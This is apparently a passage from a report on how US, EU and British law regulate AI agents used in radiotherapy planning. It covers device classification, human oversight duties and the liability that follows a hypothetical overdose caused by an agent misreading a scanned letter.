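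FDA has a separate category for contouring tools, and its definition in *TPLC*, a database of device types, excludes plan optimisation, primary dose calculation and adaptive AI. An agent that both draws the target and optimises the dose would therefore probably need clearance as a planning system. An agent that keeps learning from finished cases, as the UT Southwestern note-writing agent could, might also count as adaptive AI.

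A clearance can also come with warnings about a product's limitations. FDA (2026) cleared Varian's AI Contouring in July for outlining organs and already diagnosed brain metastases. According to Varian's summary, the CT data included relatively few patients under 50, whose contours may need more careful review. A hospital that ignored such a warning would find it harder to defend itself after an injury.

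### When an agent that reads records counts as a device

US law exempts some software that advises health professionals. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the exemption applies only if the software meets all four of these conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
- It works from medical information such as reports, single test results and guidelines.
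- It supports a professional's decision without giving a specific treatment directive.
- The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and doesn't have to rely primarily on it.

FDA's first example of software that fails these conditions is a program that uses CT or MR images to create a radiotherapy plan for a professional to review. A physician's sign-off therefore doesn't exempt a planning agent from device law. Agents that read only text are harder to classify. The table applies the guidance, which is not legally binding, to the tasks described earlier.

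| Task | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise notes, radiology reports and test results | Exempt, if the oncologist can check the basis | Summaries of patient data are among FDA's exempt examples |
| List the dose schedules that guidelines allow | Exempt on the same condition | It offers options |
| Recommend one schedule when several are reasonable | Device | It gives a specific treatment output |
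| Outline a tumour on a CT scan | Device | It analyses an image |
| Make a dose plan from a CT scan | Device | FDA names this case |

The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. That policy would help an agent making a simple drug choice more than an agent choosing between 60 Gy in 20 fractions and 78 Gy in 39.

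Software that analyzes repeated blood tests is a borderline case. FDA treats a single laboratory value as information, but it treats repeated readings of the heart-muscle protein troponin over 24 hours as a pattern, which makes software that analyzes them a device. An agent that calculates a PSA doubling time from results months apart falls between these examples, probably closer to the single value.

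The FDA also recommends that the output show what is missing or unknown, partly because of automation bias. An agent that writes "no previous radiotherapy" without mentioning the letters it did not search would have a weaker claim to the exemption than one that lists those letters.

### Updates to cleared software

Companies often obtain a new clearance for a new version. FDA (2023) cleared version 3 of Radformation's contouring program AutoContour, FDA (2024) cleared version 4, and FDA (2026) cleared version 5. Smaller changes may not need a new clearance, but the manufacturer must still review, approve and document them, as FDA's letter to Varian points out.

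A company can also use a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each must pass, and the risks. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. The plan for a radiotherapy planning agent might allow a switch to a newer language model only if the new version meets every spinal cord limit that the old one met on a fixed set of past cases. Extending the agent to patients who have had radiotherapy before would probably fall outside such a plan, because it changes what the product is for.

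Building an agent on another company's language model adds a difficulty, because the supplier may change or withdraw the model. FDA raised this problem in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, which sought comments and set no rules. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, FDA asks how to handle such updates and whether supervisory software agents could do some of the monitoring once a product is on sale. The proposals include testing a changed product against its original benchmarks and having independent clinicians review samples of real outputs. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) adds that, in FDA's framework, risk generally rises as software becomes more directive or autonomous.

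### Planning agents and the market

As of October 2026, no language-model agent that plans radiotherapy appears to have FDA clearance. This is hard to confirm because FDA describes its list of AI devices as incomplete and in 2025 was still looking for ways to mark those that contain language models. Companies can also announce a clearance late. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) reports that FDA cleared UpDoc's insulin-management software in December 2025, six months before the company publicised the clearance. UpDoc calls the software the first cleared device with patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). So FDA is willing to clear an agent of this general kind, though insulin dosing has little in common with radiotherapy planning.

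Hospitals can already buy automation without such an agent. GE HealthCare's *ESTRO 2026 Congress* describes software that sends a CT scan directly to the planning system RayStation for contouring and optimisation. The company claims early users cut the time between simulation and plan from seven days to seven minutes. If the seven days included queues and other work, the comparison has the same flaw as UT Southwestern's.

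The project that Siemens Healthineers and the chip company NVIDIA presented in Berlin on 21 October 2026 is at a much earlier stage. ICT&health's *Siemens Healthineers und NVIDIA entwickeln KI für Strahlentherapie* (2026) lists its three areas as AI in treatment planning, digital simulation of patients, and data processing during treatment. For planning, NVIDIA says the partners are exploring its Nemotron language models for "agentic co-planning" to help oncologists evaluate and refine treatment strategies. Fast dose calculation and live sensor data could follow.

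The co-planning agent is a development project and has not been cleared. NVIDIA announced it without claiming clearance or giving test results or a launch date. Approvals for Siemens Healthineers' existing tools don't cover it. For example, Siemens Healthineers (2026) announced in May that its AI contouring for Eclipse had received a CE mark, which allows sale in the European Union, but that product only draws contours.

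### Device classes and the AI Act in the European Union

Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies decision software mainly by the harm a wrong decision could cause the patient.

| Possible result of a wrong decision | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration of health | III |
| Serious deterioration of health, or surgery | IIb |
| Less serious harm | IIa |

Another rule places devices that control a radiotherapy machine, or directly influence its performance, in class IIb. Manufacturers generally sell planning systems in that class. An agent that also chose the prescription might belong in class III, since a wrong dose to the spinal cord can paralyse a patient permanently. Regulators have not settled how Rule 11 would apply to such an agent.

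Before a product in any of the three classes can be sold, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a member state) must assess the product or the manufacturer's quality system. A hospital that builds an agent for its own patients can avoid this step under Article 5(5) of the Regulation. The hospital must show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, document the design, and review its experience in use. It can't transfer the agent to another hospital. This exemption could be very important because universities and hospitals built most of the planning agents described so far.

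The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An approval button would hardly be enough if the oncologist could not see which records the agent had opened. No court has yet decided how much time or information effective oversight requires.

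These duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. For uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, they will apply from 2 December 2027.

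The rules could change again before then, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising Rule 11 and moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties would not apply directly. An in-house agent may fall outside the high-risk category in any case, because no notified body assesses it.

### Who may authorise the radiation

Radiation-protection law applies whatever software a hospital uses. Directive 2013/59/Euratom, which EU countries implement in national law, requires a practitioner to take clinical responsibility for every medical exposure. A practitioner is a doctor or other health professional entitled to take that responsibility. They must justify the exposure, by judging that its benefit outweighs its harm, and take part in optimising it. For radiotherapy, staff must plan the dose to each patient's target individually and verify its delivery.

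The directive also requires the practitioner or the referring doctor, as national law specifies, to seek relevant earlier records where practicable. An agent can help with the search but can't take over the duty. A practitioner may delegate practical tasks only to individuals entitled to perform them, which excludes programs.

A medical physics expert must be closely involved in radiotherapy, except in some standardised treatments with radioactive drugs. The expert is responsible for measuring and calculating dose, and contributes to quality assurance, the acceptance testing of equipment and the analysis of accidents. A hospital that installs a planning agent would therefore need the expert to help decide how to test it, even if the agent had a CE mark.

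In Great Britain, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017, known as IR(ME)R, assign similar duties to named roles. (Northern Ireland has its own version.)

| Role | Duty when an agent helps with planning |
|---|---|
| Employer, usually the hospital trust or health board | Write procedures, train staff, keep equipment under quality assurance, investigate accidents |
| Referrer | Supply enough medical information to justify the treatment |
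| Practitioner, usually the oncologist | Justify the exposure |
| Operator | Answer for each practical task performed, such as planning or checking |
| Medical physics expert | Advise on dose, equipment and optimisation |

The regulations don't recognise software as an operator. A dosimetrist who starts the agent and accepts its plan would probably be the operator for that task. Breaching the regulations can be a criminal offence, but a person who took all reasonable steps and exercised due diligence has a defence. Hospitals must also report significant accidental or unintended exposures to the enforcing authority, which in England is the Care Quality Commission.

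In the United States, individual states license physicians and regulate linear accelerators, and many also regulate or license medical physicists. FDA clearance lets a company sell a planning tool, but it doesn't authorise anyone to irradiate a particular patient.

### Professional guidance on AI

Guidance from professional bodies usually isn't law, but courts may use it as evidence of what careful practice looks like. The European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology (ESTRO) and the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) have produced the closest thing to a common standard for AI in radiotherapy, *A joint ESTRO and AAPM guideline for development, clinical validation and reporting* (Hurkmans, Bibault and colleagues, 2024). It covers AI models but doesn't set out rules for an agent that chooses its own steps and sends commands to a treatment planning system.

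The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Physics* (2023) describes what physicists should know and do when hospitals adopt AI, including testing and quality assurance, and proposes a training syllabus. It too predates the planning agents. ASTRO's general safety framework, *Safety Is No Accident* (2019), covers staffing, roles and peer review. ASTRO does not appear to have issued a standard for language-model planning agents.

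Hospitals can still apply much of this guidance to agents, such as its support for testing software on local patients and keeping a physicist involved. But it does not specify which commands an agent may send without approval or whether a reviewer must read the agent's log. After an injury, expert witnesses would have to argue these points without an agreed standard.

### One overdose and four possible defendants

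In a variation of the earlier case, the agent opens the scanned letter about the previous chest treatment of the woman with the painful vertebra. It misreads the letter as describing radiotherapy she declined, and writes "no previous radiotherapy". The oncologist approves 30 Gy in 10 fractions, and the physics checks pass. As before, the two courses together take her spinal cord well over the published limit, and a year later she can't walk. She can't sue the agent, because software has no legal personality.

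| Party | What it may have to answer for | What it might reply |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The agent misread a legible letter, or the instructions gave no warning about scanned documents | The instructions told staff to verify earlier treatment |
| Hospital | It didn't test the agent on scanned letters, or gave staff too little time to check | It tested and monitored the agent, and trained its staff |
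| Oncologist | She accepted the summary without opening the letter or asking the patient | Careful colleagues would have relied on the same summary |
| Physicist | He approved the agent for use without adequate tests, or skipped a required check of earlier treatment | The dose calculation was correct, and checking the history was someone else's task |

In a negligence claim, courts generally ask what a reasonably careful professional would have done. The oncologist's position looks weak by that standard, because doctors ordinarily ask patients about earlier radiotherapy and the woman could probably have mentioned her chest treatment. Relying on the agent would be easier to defend if she had been too confused to answer and the agent had been right about earlier treatment in thousands of cases. However, there is no established practice yet for using planning agents.

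The hospital may have to pay for an employee's negligence as well as its own. In the UK, patients treated by the National Health Service normally claim against the NHS body rather than the individual doctor. In the United States, whether the hospital is liable for an oncologist's negligence depends on state law and on whether the oncologist is an employee or an independent contractor. If the hospital built the agent, it may face claims as both developer and user.

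The physicist can't rely entirely on the dose calculation being correct. A court would probably ask who was responsible for comparing the plan with earlier treatments and whether the hospital's procedures covered scanned letters. Individuals can also face criminal charges. Gage and McCormick (2004), in *We Did Nothing Wrong*, report that Panamanian prosecutors charged three physicists after the accident described earlier.

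The developer's liability is changing fastest in Europe. A new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The woman would have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless. If technical complexity made the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, a court could presume it, provided she showed it was likely. The oncologist's mistake would not reduce what the developer owed her, although the developer could try to recover part of the money from the hospital. The company that supplied the language model might also be liable as the maker of a defective component.

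No equivalent EU law makes it easier to sue a hospital for negligent use of AI. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so national rules on medical negligence still apply.

In the United States, a developer could not usually defeat a liability claim by pointing to a 510(k) clearance. The Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that clearance did not block the state-law claims in that case, largely because the 510(k) process tests equivalence, not safety. But courts disagree about whether software counts as a product, and in many states a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn by warning the physician. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, found little case law on AI and drew on claims about older medical software. British law is also unclear on whether software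 supplied without a physical product falls under strict product liability.

It is even debatable whether this was an "unintended exposure", because the machine delivered exactly the 30 Gy that the oncologist had approved. The Euratom directive defines the term as an exposure significantly different from what was intended for a given purpose. The better view is that it was unintended, since she intended a safe palliative treatment, not a paralysing cumulative dose. But a reporting system that only compares planned with delivered dose would not flag the case.

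The agent's log could settle much of the dispute, since it would show whether the agent opened the letter and what the oncologist saw. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, hospitals will have to keep the logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months. Radiation injury to the spinal cord usually takes longer than that to appear, so a hospital that kept logs for only six months could delete the main evidence before the patient had any symptoms.
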